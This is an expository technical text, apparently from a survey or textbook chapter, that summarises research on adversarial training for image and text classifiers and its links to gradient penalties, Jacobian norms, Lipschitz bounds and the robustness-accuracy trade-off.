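An attacker can change only the input, but a training procedure can also perturb the intermediate values in the network's hidden layers. The 2014 experiments with this method gave inconsistent results. If the outputs of hidden units have no upper limit, the network can make those outputs so large that a perturbation of fixed size has little effect. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore judged that perturbing the input is usually better.

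In *Regularizing Deep Networks Using Efficient Layerwise Adversarial Training*, Sankaranarayanan et al. (2018) perturbed every layer without an extra pass through the network. Ordinary training already computes the gradient of the loss at each layer. They stored the signs of these gradients from one batch of images and added them, suitably scaled, to the hidden layers while processing the next batch.

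The gains in accuracy were larger than on MNIST. A 56-layer residual network (a common deep image classifier) improved from 91.53% to 94.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 68.2% to 71.4% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. On ImageNet, the older network AlexNet improved from 56.1% to 59.2%. On another CIFAR-100 comparison using one network, the method reached 72.3%, dropout reached 70.5%, and the two combined reached 73.1%.

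A further comparison on CIFAR-10, without dropout or data augmentation, separated the effects on clean and robust accuracy:

| What training perturbs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM, budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.4% | 34.7% |
| Input only, FGSM | 88.7% | 77.1% |
| Hidden layers, FGSM | 90.9% | 69.9% |
| Hidden layers, previous batch's gradients | 91.2% | 68.4% |
| The same, mixed with the ordinary loss | 91.5% | 64.8% |

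The four adversarial methods rank in exactly opposite orders on clean accuracy and robustness. To explain this, Sankaranarayanan and Chellappa measured how strongly a small network responds to changes in different directions of the input. Input-only FGSM training weakened the response in every direction, including those that help distinguish the classes. Layerwise training weakened the response mainly in directions where it was already small.

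### Virtual adversarial training

Standard adversarial training needs labels, because the attacker tries to raise the loss for the correct answer. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, removed this requirement. Their attacker looks for the perturbation that most changes the network's own prediction, whatever the correct label is. Write $p(x)$ for the probabilities that the network currently assigns to the classes and $D$ for a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The penalty on an input is then

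$$\max_{\|r\|_2\le\varepsilon} D\big(p(x),\,p(x+r)\big)$$

Training minimises the ordinary loss on labelled inputs plus the average of this penalty over all inputs, labelled and unlabelled. A single gradient step from $r=0$ cannot find the worst $r$, because the two predictions agree there, so $D$ is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Miyato and colleagues instead approximate the direction in which $D$ curves upwards most steeply. The procedure takes at most three times as much computation as ordinary training.

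They contrast this with penalties on the weights. In a deep network, the effect of shrinking one layer's weights depends on the weights in the other layers. For example, in a network of ReLU units (which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero), doubling the weights and biases that feed a layer and halving the weights that leave it changes the L2 penalty but not the network's output. The virtual adversarial penalty stays the same, because it depends only on the function the network computes.

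An early version of virtual adversarial training reached 0.64% error on MNIST, according to results that Nøkland collected. The 2017 version had its most notable success when few of the training images had labels, achieving the best results of its time on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Training can use unlabelled images to find where the network's predictions change too abruptly, even though the correct classes are unknown.

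### Larger budgets and full datasets

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, trained networks against PGD while varying the perturbation budget and the amount of data. With few training examples, adversarial training raised clean accuracy, most clearly on MNIST. The advantage shrank as they added examples, and with enough data the adversarially trained networks had lower clean accuracy than standard ones. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that a small dataset may not be enough to learn a good classifier, so it helps to also teach the network that small changes do not alter the label.

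On the full datasets the outcome depended on the budget. The table gives their results for L∞ perturbations.

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, half clean and half adversarial | Clean accuracy, adversarial only | Robust accuracy, adversarial only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.31% | 99.43% | 99.36% | 95.05% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.31% | 99.17% | 97.37% | 89.92% |
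| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 92.20% | 90.13% | 89.64% | 69.92% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 92.20% | 88.27% | 86.54% | 57.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 92.20% | 84.72% | 79.57% | 41.93% |

Adversarial training improves ordinary accuracy only on MNIST with the small perturbation budget, where it classifies at most 12 more images in 10,000 correctly. On CIFAR-10, it lowers ordinary accuracy by about 2.5 points at a quarter of the usual budget and by 12.6 points at the usual budget. Mixing clean images into training recovers part of this loss, but at 8/255 it lowers robust accuracy from 41.93% to 37.56%.

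A similar pattern appears among networks without adversarial training. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 ImageNet classifiers and found that the more accurate ones tended to misclassify images after smaller perturbations. The curve fitted to the L∞ size of these perturbations falls by about half between 70% and 80% accuracy. This is a correlation across different designs, so it cannot establish that accuracy itself causes the fragility.

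### A dataset on which robustness must cost accuracy

These losses might have come from imperfect training. Tsipras and colleagues therefore constructed a dataset on which no method can avoid the conflict between accuracy and robustness. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 95%, and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the other $d$ features is normally distributed with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

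With $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$, each weak feature alone barely predicts the label, but their average has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01. The sign of this average therefore gives the right label about 99.9% of the time, much better than the first feature. An attacker who can change every feature by up to $2\eta=0.06$ can shift the weak features by $-0.06y$. This gives them a mean of $-0.03y$, exactly as if they had come from the other class, so the sign of their average is now wrong about 99.9% of the time. The first feature is +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot reverse its sign.

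Their theorem covers every classifier, not just the average. If clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, robust accuracy against this attacker is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p=0.95$ this is $19\delta$, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. On clean data, the first feature contradicts the label on 5% of inputs, and a classifier with 1% error overall can get at most a fifth of these wrong. The attack makes the other 95% of inputs look like contradictory inputs with the opposite label. The classifier gets an attacked input right only where it would have misclassified a clean contradictory one, so it gets at most a fifth of them right, and 0.95 × 20% = 19%.

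A classifier that uses only the first feature has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. Adversarial training of a linear support vector machine finds this classifier, for the same reason as in the previous case. The L∞ attacker subtracts $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$ from every margin. A unit of weight on a weak feature adds $\eta$ to the margin on average, but the attack subtracts $\varepsilon$, so when $\varepsilon\ge2\eta$ the weight lowers the average margin under attack. Ordinary training reaches over 99% clean accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy.

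More data cannot remove this conflict, because it comes from the distribution itself. It is harder to establish whether photographs resemble this distribution. People recognise objects accurately and are not fooled by small pixel changes, which suggests that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score below machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use fragile features that people ignore. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may still depend on such features and lose accuracy without them. The theorem proves that a conflict is possible, and the CIFAR-10 figures are consistent with one, but neither shows that it is unavoidable on CIFAR-10.

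### Splitting robust error in two

A network can fail under attack either because it was already wrong or because the input lies too close to the decision boundary. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, write this as

$$\text{robust error} = \text{clean error} + \text{boundary error}$$

where the boundary error is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of the boundary. The two parts can pull in opposite directions. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the correct label alternates every $\varepsilon$. A perfect classifier has no clean error, but every point is within $\varepsilon$ of a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no boundary, and both its errors are 50%.

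Their training method, TRADES, gives each part its own term:

$$L\big(f(x),y\big) + \frac{1}{\lambda}\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x),f(x')\big)$$

The first term rewards correct answers on clean inputs. The second compares the network's prediction on the clean input with its prediction on the altered one, and pushes the boundary away from the data. Like the virtual adversarial penalty, it does not use the label. Increasing $1/\lambda$ buys robustness at the price of accuracy. With an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, an L∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and a 20-step PGD attack, Zhang and colleagues measured:

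| Weight on the second term, $1/\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The trade-off between clean and robust accuracy steadily worsens as the value increases. Going from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by 18.2, while going from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.1, going from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. Zhang and colleagues think this is because the task is easier.

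With a larger network on CIFAR-10 and $1/\lambda=6$, TRADES reached 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy. Mądry and colleagues' network reached 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% robust accuracy under the same attack, and ordinary training gave 95.29% clean accuracy. A very similar penalty had improved clean accuracy for Miyato and colleagues on CIFAR-10 when labels were scarce. In the TRADES experiment, every image had a label, and the perturbation budget and penalty weight were chosen for robustness.

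### A smaller gap and a higher error

Statisticians often judge a regulariser by the gap between a model's performance on training data and on new data. Wen, Li and Jia (2020) found in *Towards Understanding the Regularization of Adversarial Robustness on Neural Networks* that adversarial training regularises deep networks by this measure. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a wider one on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced ImageNet, with increasing L∞ budgets. As the budget grew, the gap between training and test loss shrank, but test error rose on all three datasets. A small gap does not guarantee good accuracy, since a classifier that always gives the same answer has no gap.

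On the two CIFAR datasets the test loss even fell while the test error rose. This is possible because the loss is much larger for confident mistakes than for unconfident ones. A network that gives the correct class a probability of 1% has a loss of 4.6 on that example, and one that gives it 40% has a loss of 0.92. Ten mistakes at 1% add 46 to the total loss, while fifteen at 40% add only about 14. Adversarial training had made the networks less confident, with more of their mistakes near the decision boundary.

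Wen and colleagues traced the lower confidence to the individual layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, whose singular values are the factors by which it stretches the input in different directions. Larger budgets made these factors more equal in most layers, so the networks responded more evenly to changes in all directions. This prevents sudden changes of prediction, but it also crowds the examples together around the boundary, and some end up slightly on the wrong side. Wen and colleagues conjecture that the layers cannot separate adversarial changes from real differences between classes and so smooth out both, but they did not test this.

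They also prove a bound on the gap for ReLU networks, measured with a loss that depends on the score margin. The bound has the form

$$\text{gap} \le \max\!\Big(0,\,1-\frac{u}{\gamma}\Big) + \text{a term that shrinks with more data}$$

where $\gamma$ is a fixed scale. The quantity $u$ is a lower limit on the margins, obtained by multiplying the smallest distance to the boundary by the smallest singular value of each layer but the last and by the smallest difference between two classes' final weights. The proof assumes that confidence falls steadily along the line from an example to the boundary. According to the bound, larger margins should mean a smaller gap, yet in the experiments the margins and the gap shrank together. Wen and colleagues respond that the bound concerns the worst case, may be loose, and served mainly to choose what to measure. The experiments are therefore better evidence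 than the theorem for how adversarial training regularises a network.

### Separate normalisation on ImageNet

Xie, Tan and colleagues (2019) suspected that batch normalisation caused part of the damage to ordinary accuracy on ImageNet (*Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition*). Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network using their mean and variance over the current batch of images. Adversarial images produce different values from clean ones, so the statistics of a mixed batch fit neither group.

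Their method, AdvProp, keeps two sets of normalisation layers and shares all the other weights. For each batch, it generates adversarial images using the second set, computes the clean loss with the first set and the adversarial loss with the second, and takes one step on the sum of the two. At test time it discards the second set. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and a five-step PGD attack, the results were:

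| Network | Ordinary training | Change with mixed adversarial training | Change with AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | −3.2 | +0.4 |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | −1.4 | +0.8 |
| EfficientNet-B0 (small) | 77.3% | −1.1 | −0.2 |
| EfficientNet-B7 (large) | 84.5% | +0.6 | +0.7 |

AdvProp improved the small EfficientNet by 0.3 points when the budget was 1/255. Large networks did better with stronger attacks. With a budget of 6/255, AdvProp took the B7 network to 85.3%, while the version without separate normalisation fell from 85.1% to 85.0%. The even larger B8 rose from 84.8% to 85.5%, then the best ImageNet result without extra training data.

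Gains were bigger on unusual images. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that are difficult for classifiers, B7's accuracy rose from 37.7% to 44.7%. On images redrawn in artistic styles without their usual textures, it rose from 21.8% to 26.6%.

Separate normalisation only partly explains the improvement, since B7 gained 0.6 points without it. Xie and colleagues attribute this gain to a stronger network and a weaker attack, as earlier ImageNet experiments that lost accuracy had used a budget of 16/255. To test how differently the networks treat clean and adversarial images, they also ran the trained networks on clean images using the adversarial set of normalisation layers. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points for the small B0 network but only 1.9 for B7, which suggests that larger networks represent the two groups more similarly. A large network is not sufficient, however, because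 ResNet-200 still lost accuracy under mixed training. Xie and colleagues leave the role of network design open.

Accuracy also depends on how training combines clean and adversarial images. When Xie and colleagues trained the medium-sized EfficientNet-B3 on adversarial images only, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 81.7% with ordinary training. Finishing the training on clean images brought accuracy to within 0.2 points of ordinary training, and the same method beat ordinary training by 0.3 points on the larger B7.

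The results also fit the finding that adversarial training helps most when data are scarce. ImageNet has over a million training images, but the largest networks have tens of millions of weights and can still overfit. They also had spare capacity for the harder examples, as the 1,600-unit maxout network did on MNIST.

Each AdvProp update takes about seven times as much computation as an ordinary one, because it adds a five-step attack and a second training pass. *Fast AdvProp* (2022), which redesigned the method to reduce the computation used by the adversarial part, found that AdvProp's accuracy dropped to 66.8%, far below the full-length result, when training was cut to 15 passes through the data to match an ordinary computing budget. Part of AdvProp's advantage over ordinary training thus depends on training for much longer.

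### Text and word embeddings

Words can't be changed by tiny amounts such as the 1/255 by which a pixel can change, so adversarial training for text usually perturbs the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. The altered embedding may not match any real word, so the perturbation regularises the model more than it imitates an attacker.

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow introduced this approach for text classification in 2016, using both adversarial and virtual adversarial perturbations. They normalised the embeddings because the model could otherwise make a perturbation of fixed size insignificant by learning larger embeddings, as maxout networks had done with their hidden layers.

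Similar methods have helped models that combine language and images. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes adversarial training that reportedly achieved the best results of its time on answering questions about pictures, commonsense reasoning about scenes, and matching images with text. As in AdvProp, the aim was better performance on ordinary inputs, so researchers could choose perturbations to improve accuracy and did not need the model to withstand a particular attacker.

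## Deep networks under small perturbations, where adversarial training becomes a gradient penalty

When the perturbation budget is small, a deep network is nearly linear around each input, so adversarial training is approximately ordinary training plus a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The exact penalties of the linear case do not carry over, because a deep network's response to a perturbation differs from input to input.

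### The first-order formula and its errors

Write $g=\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)$ for that gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises with each input value. Write $H$ for the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature, or how fast the gradient itself changes. For a smooth loss, Taylor's theorem gives

$$L(x+\delta) = L(x) + g^\top\delta + \tfrac12\,\delta^\top H\,\delta + \dots$$

If $\delta$ is tiny, only the first two terms matter. The attacker then faces a linear function with weights $g$ and can raise it by at most $\varepsilon\|g\|_*$, so

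$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(x+\delta)\;\approx\; L(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_xL(x)\|_*$$

An L∞ budget penalises the L1 norm of the gradient, and an L2 budget penalises its L2 norm. Consider the earlier linear classifier with weights (0.6, −0.8) and margin 1.4. Under an L∞ budget of 0.1, the formula predicts that the loss rises by 0.0277. The true rise is 0.0293, and the curvature term accounts for almost all of the difference. That term grows with the square of the budget, so the formula quickly becomes less accurate as the budget increases. At a budget of 1, it predicts a rise of 0.28, while the true rise is 0.47.

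Curvature can also change which perturbation is worst. For example, suppose a classifier has two inputs and three classes, where the correct class always scores 0 and the other two score $-4+10x_1$ and $-7+100x_2$. At $x=(0,0)$ it gives the correct class a probability of 98%. The gradient of the loss is 0.18 for $x_1$ and 0.09 for $x_2$, because the class that depends on $x_1$ is the likelier mistake. Under an L2 budget of 0.1, the formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.02. A single full step along the gradient raises it by 0.10, and the classifier is still correct. The gradient there points almost entirely along $x_2$, and a second step in that direction causes a misclassification, with a loss about 3 higher than at the start. Adding the curvature term raises the original estimate only to about 0.06. A penalty on the gradient at $x$, or training on one-step adversarial examples, would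 do little about this weakness.

ReLU networks add another source of error because they are piecewise linear, with kinks where the pieces meet. Suppose the loss along some direction is $10\max(0,\,t-0.01)$, where $t$ is the distance moved. At $t=0$ both the gradient and the curvature are zero, yet at $t=0.1$ the loss has risen by 0.9. An attack with several steps and a random start can find such a rise, but a one-step attack from $x$ cannot. This is one way a network trained on FGSM examples can withstand FGSM but fail under PGD.

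### From double backpropagation to DataGrad

Penalising the input gradient predates adversarial examples. In 1991 Drucker and LeCun proposed double backpropagation, which adds this penalty because a classifier that is less sensitive to small input changes should do better on new inputs. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) showed that double backpropagation is the L2 case of the formula above. They also showed that, for small budgets, training on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial losses, as in the 2014 MNIST experiments, amounts to adding a gradient penalty of strength $\varepsilon/2$.

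A gradient penalty is awkward to train with. To reduce it, the training algorithm needs to know how the input gradient changes with each weight, which involves a very large matrix of mixed second derivatives. Ororbia, Kifer and Giles (2016), in *Unifying Adversarial Training Algorithms with Flexible Deep Data Gradient Regularization*, avoided computing the matrix. They needed only its product with one vector $v$, and they estimated this by computing the weight gradient at $x$ and at $x+\phi v$, subtracting, and dividing by a small number $\phi$. For an L1 penalty, $v$ is the sign of the input gradient, so $x+\phi v$ is an FGSM example. With penalty strength $\lambda$, the weights then move against

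$$\Big(1-\frac{\lambda}{\phi}\Big)\nabla_\theta L(x) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{\phi}\,\nabla_\theta L(x+\phi v)$$

Setting $\lambda=\phi/2$ gives the equal mixture of 2014, and setting $\lambda=\phi$ gives Nøkland's training on FGSM examples alone. Ororbia and colleagues call the general method DataGrad and fit several other early methods into it, including virtual adversarial training. The match between adversarial training and a gradient penalty is only as accurate as the finite difference. Ororbia and colleagues searched values of $\phi$ between 0.005 and 0.1, but the 2014 experiments used a budget of 0.25, where the two can differ considerably.

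On MNIST, DataGrad did better than L1 and L2 weight penalties on both clean and adversarial images, in networks with three hidden layers of 784 units. The most robust network combined DataGrad with an extra task, predicting how far an image had been rotated. The adversarial images came from a single gradient step, so the experiment did not test how the networks would do against PGD.

### Input dimension

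Simon-Gabriel and colleagues used the formula to ask why larger images seem easier to attack. In a single unit with $d$ inputs, standard initialisation gives the weights a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$, which keeps the output at a constant scale. An L∞ attacker can move the output by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights, or about $\varepsilon\times d\times 1/\sqrt d=\varepsilon\sqrt d$. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth proportional to $d$ because they held the average size of the weights fixed.

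Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same $\sqrt d$ growth in vulnerability holds at initialisation for almost any feedforward ReLU network. Going from CIFAR-10 images to 224 by 224 colour photographs multiplies $d$ by 49, so the vulnerability should grow about sevenfold.

The proof covers only untrained networks, so they tested trained ones as well. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, which adds no information. After training, clean accuracy did not depend on image size, but the L1 norm of the gradient still grew with $\sqrt d$. Stronger PGD training reduced this growth and eventually removed it, at about the point where clean accuracy began to fall.

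They also tested whether a gradient penalty can replace adversarial training by training small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with a penalty on the L1 or L2 norm of the gradient, with one-step adversarial examples, or with seven-step PGD. All these methods reached nearly the same trade-offs between clean accuracy and vulnerability. The choice of norm made little difference because the L1 and L2 norms of the gradient were almost proportional to each other across the networks.

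The attacks in this comparison could change each pixel by 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. The match is good evidence for the first-order formula at that size but little evidence for it at larger budgets. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that as training went on, the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images. Penalising gradients at training points therefore does not necessarily make the network smooth elsewhere.

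### Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann's exact equivalence

The gradient of the loss describes how the loss responds to small changes in the input. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, studied how all the class scores respond together and found conditions under which adversarial training is exactly equivalent to a penalty.

Let $f(x)$ be the list of class scores, or logits, that the network turns into probabilities. In a ReLU network each hidden unit is either on or off at a given input, and the full list of these states is the activation pattern. While the pattern stays the same, the network is an exactly linear function of its input:

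$$f(x+\delta)=f(x)+J(x)\,\delta,\qquad J(x)=W_K\,\Phi_{K-1}W_{K-1}\cdots\Phi_1W_1$$

Here $W_1,\dots,W_K$ are the weight matrices of the $K$ layers, and each $\Phi$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. The matrix $J(x)$ is called the Jacobian. Its operator norm is the most that it can enlarge a perturbation, measuring the perturbation in the $\ell_p$ norm and the change in the logits in the $\ell_q$ norm:

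$$\|J\|_{p,q}=\max_{\|v\|_p=1}\|Jv\|_q$$

When both norms are L2, this is the spectral norm, which equals the largest singular value. The theorem rests on these conditions:

- The activation pattern is the same at every input within the perturbation budget.
- The attacker maximises $\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_q$, the distance between the clean and attacked logits, where $p$ and $q$ are each 1, 2 or ∞.
- The attacker uses PGD with a step size that tends to infinity, so that every step lands on the edge of the allowed region.

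Since $f(x+\delta)-f(x)=J(x)\delta$, the training objective becomes

$$L(x)+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\|_q \;=\; L(x)+\lambda\,\varepsilon\,\|J(x)\|_{p,q}$$

Roth and colleagues call the penalty data-dependent because it measures the Jacobian at the training inputs.

The rest of the proof shows that PGD finds the worst perturbation by the same steps as the power method, a standard way to compute the largest singular value of a matrix. The power method starts with any direction $v$, computes $u=Jv$, replaces $v$ with $J^\top u$, rescales it, and repeats. If $J$ multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and the second by 1, and $v$ starts with equal coordinates, their ratio is 9 to 1 after one round and 81 to 1 after two, so $v$ quickly approaches the direction that $J$ enlarges most. In PGD, the forward pass corresponds to multiplying by $J$, and the backward pass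 multiplies by $J^\top$. For some pairs of norms, such as L∞ for the input and L2 for the logits, computing the operator norm exactly is NP-hard, so the iteration gives only an estimate.

The theorem does not cover standard adversarial training, which uses the cross-entropy loss on attacked inputs. With that loss, PGD makes the same kind of forward and backward passes, but computes $u$ from the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. The theorem's objective is closer to that of TRADES, which also compares the network's outputs on clean and attacked inputs.

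### The CIFAR-10 experiments

Roth and colleagues trained a seven-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 in several ways, tuning each penalty so that clean accuracy roughly matched that of adversarial training. They then attacked the networks with ten-step PGD.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Robustness compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | |
| Adversarial, L2 budget 1.75 | 83.6% | Much higher |
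| Penalty on the spectral norm of $J(x)$ | 84.6% | Much higher, same as L2 adversarial training |
| Adversarial, L∞ budget 8/255 | 82.9% | Much higher |
| Penalty on the operator norm of $J(x)$, L∞ to L2 | 83.0% | Much higher, same as L∞ adversarial training |
| Penalty on the spectral norm of each layer's weights | 81.5% | Little changed |

L2 adversarial training and the spectral-norm penalty on the Jacobian also gave similar results on a much larger network, a wide residual network. Its clean accuracy was 96.3% with ordinary training, 91.8% with adversarial training and 91.3% with the penalty, and the last two methods made it equally robust.

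To see why, they extracted the full Jacobian at 200 test images. Adversarial training and the Jacobian penalty both reduced its singular values strongly. In every trained network, the adversarial perturbations pointed mostly along the directions with the largest singular values.

A budget of 8/255 is far too large for the activation pattern to stay fixed, so the theorem does not strictly apply to these experiments. Roth and colleagues therefore measured how far the networks departed from their linear approximation. Networks trained with adversarial training or the Jacobian penalty stayed close to linear over the whole region the attacker could reach, but the ordinary network did not. Both methods also enlarged the regions with a constant activation pattern around real images, but not around random points.

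Given these results, the equivalence describes the finished networks well. It is a weaker account of how training produced them, since an untrained or ordinarily trained network is not linear over such distances and the training makes it linear. Ten-step PGD is also a weaker test than AutoAttack, so the two methods might perform differently under stronger attacks.

### Why gradient and Frobenius penalties may fall short

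According to Roth and colleagues, a penalty on the input gradient corresponds to a single round of the power method, as does FGSM training. The loss fixes the direction $u$ in the space of logits, and one backward pass gives the matching input direction, which may be far from the one that the Jacobian amplifies most. In the three-class example, the Jacobian has singular values 100 and 10. The attacker does best by moving $x_2$, which the Jacobian amplifies by a factor of 100, but the gradient of the loss points mainly along $x_1$.

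The Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, the square root of the sum of its squared singular values, is a looser substitute. A Jacobian with singular values 5 and 0 has the same Frobenius norm as one with singular values 3.54 and 3.54, but an L2 attacker can do 41% more damage to the first. Penalising the Frobenius norm also shrinks the Jacobian in directions that attackers don't use.

Roth and colleagues did not train networks with either penalty, so they support this part of their argument only with the measured alignment between attacks and singular directions. Their argument seems to conflict with the results of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who found gradient penalties as effective as PGD training. The different perturbation budgets probably explain this, because a network is much closer to linear over 0.5% of the pixel range than over about 3% (8/255).

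### Learning rate and input curvature

Training can also flatten a network without any penalty. Gradient descent with a large learning rate cannot settle where the training loss curves sharply as a function of the weights, because each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, proved that this effect can carry over to the inputs. A network trained with a larger learning rate should end with smaller curvature of the loss with respect to the input, on average over the randomness of training.

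The result assumes that training is close to convergence and stable, that the loss is smooth, and that a ratio computed from each layer's activations, weights and gradients does not fall as the learning rate rises. Mehrpanah and colleagues measured how easily small perturbations change attribution maps, which show which parts of an input most affected a prediction. On image classifiers, a larger learning rate made gradient-based maps more stable with about a quarter of the computation of an explicit curvature penalty. Maps based on softmax attention, the standard way for transformer models to weigh parts of their input, often did not become more stable.

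These experiments are relevant to the curvature term in the expansion above, which gradient penalties omit. They do not show that a larger learning rate raises robust accuracy, because an attacker can exploit a large gradient even when the loss has no curvature.

### What the weights say about sensitivity

The Jacobian is a product of weight matrices with some units switched off, and switching units off never enlarges anything. Its largest singular value therefore satisfies, at every input,

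$$\sigma(J(x))\;\le\;\sigma(W_1)\,\sigma(W_2)\cdots\sigma(W_K)$$

The right-hand side is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant in the L2 norm, and it links weight penalties to robustness. Weight decay shrinks $S$, the sum of the squared Frobenius norms of all the layers. Because a matrix's spectral norm is at most its Frobenius norm, the product of the $K$ spectral norms is at most $(S/K)^{K/2}$. In a seven-layer network, halving $S$ lowers this bound by a factor of about 11.

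The true sensitivity can lie far below the ceiling. Suppose the first layer multiplies one input by 10 and the other by 0.1, and the second layer does the reverse:

$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}10&0\\0&0.1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.1&0\\0&10\end{pmatrix}$$

Each matrix has spectral norm 10, so the bound is 100. Together they return each positive input unchanged, and the network's Lipschitz constant is 1. Five such pairs in a row still have a Lipschitz constant of 1, but the bound is now $10^{10}$. The bound is large because it assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most.

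The last row of the table gives results for a penalty of this kind, proposed by Yoshida and Miyato. It lowered clean accuracy by 12 points, left the Jacobian's singular values almost as large as in ordinary training, and gave little robustness. Roth and colleagues point out that a good classifier's output has to change steeply somewhere between the classes, and a bound that holds for every possible input penalises this steepness even where there are no images. Batch normalisation may also have contributed to the poor result, since it can undo a reduction in the weights.

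A network with smaller weights can even be less robust. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number*, studied pruning, which sets most of a network's weights to zero and so lowers the Lipschitz bound. Moderate pruning can help robustness, but heavy pruning reduces it sharply. They attribute the decline to the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest, which rises as more weights are pruned. A layer with singular values 1 and 0.001 never enlarges a perturbation. But if the information that separates two classes lies along the direction with singular value 0.001, the layer shrinks it a thousandfold, while a perturbation along the other direction keeps its full size. Robustness depends on the size of the perturbation relative to the margin, and a Lipschitz bound describes only the perturbation.

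### A kernel norm as an umbrella

*On Regularization and Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* relates these penalties to a single quantity. It treats a network as a function of the kind that kernel methods fit, with the norm $\|f\|_{\mathcal H}$ as the measure of its complexity. If the kernel's features never move further than the input does, then

$$|f(x+\delta)-f(x)|\;\le\;\|f\|_{\mathcal H}\,\|\delta\|_2$$

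We cannot compute this norm for a deep network, but we can bound it from below and above. By the inequality, the largest change an attacker can cause, divided by the budget, is a lower bound, and so is the L2 norm of the input gradient. The spectral norms of the layers give an upper bound. Adversarial training and gradient penalties therefore reduce a lower bound on the norm, while spectral penalties on the weights reduce an upper bound.

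This explains the difference in the experiments above. A small lower estimate at the training points does not ensure a small norm, so the function may still be fragile elsewhere. A small upper estimate does ensure a small norm, but if the estimate is loose, the penalty can damage accuracy long before it restricts the function. The same work reports that penalties derived from the kernel view helped with small datasets and adversarial robustness, and it derives margin-dependent bounds on robust error for new inputs.

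### The law of robustness

The number of weights matters as well as their size. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model needs far more parameters to fit noisy data smoothly than merely to fit them. Suppose there are $n$ training examples with $d$ input values each, and labels between −1 and 1 whose noise has variance $\sigma^2$. If a model with $p$ parameters has a mean squared training error below $\sigma^2$ by at least $\tau$, it must have fitted some of the noise. With high probability, every such model then satisfies, up to logarithmic factors,

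$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\;\gtrsim\;\frac{\tau}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

About $n$ parameters can be enough to fit the data, but the Lipschitz constant is then at least of order $\sqrt d$. Keeping it from growing with $d$ takes about $nd$ parameters. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, that is about 154 million if $d$ is the full input dimension of 3,072.

The proof assumes isoperimetry, meaning that any smooth function of the inputs is nearly constant over most of the distribution. High-dimensional Gaussian data have this property. A nearly constant function seldom matches random labels, so a fixed function with Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$ fits all $n$ of them with probability at most about $e^{-nd/\Lambda^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if $p$ is at least about $nd/\Lambda^2$. Rearranging gives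 the law, $\Lambda \gtrsim \sqrt{nd/p}$.

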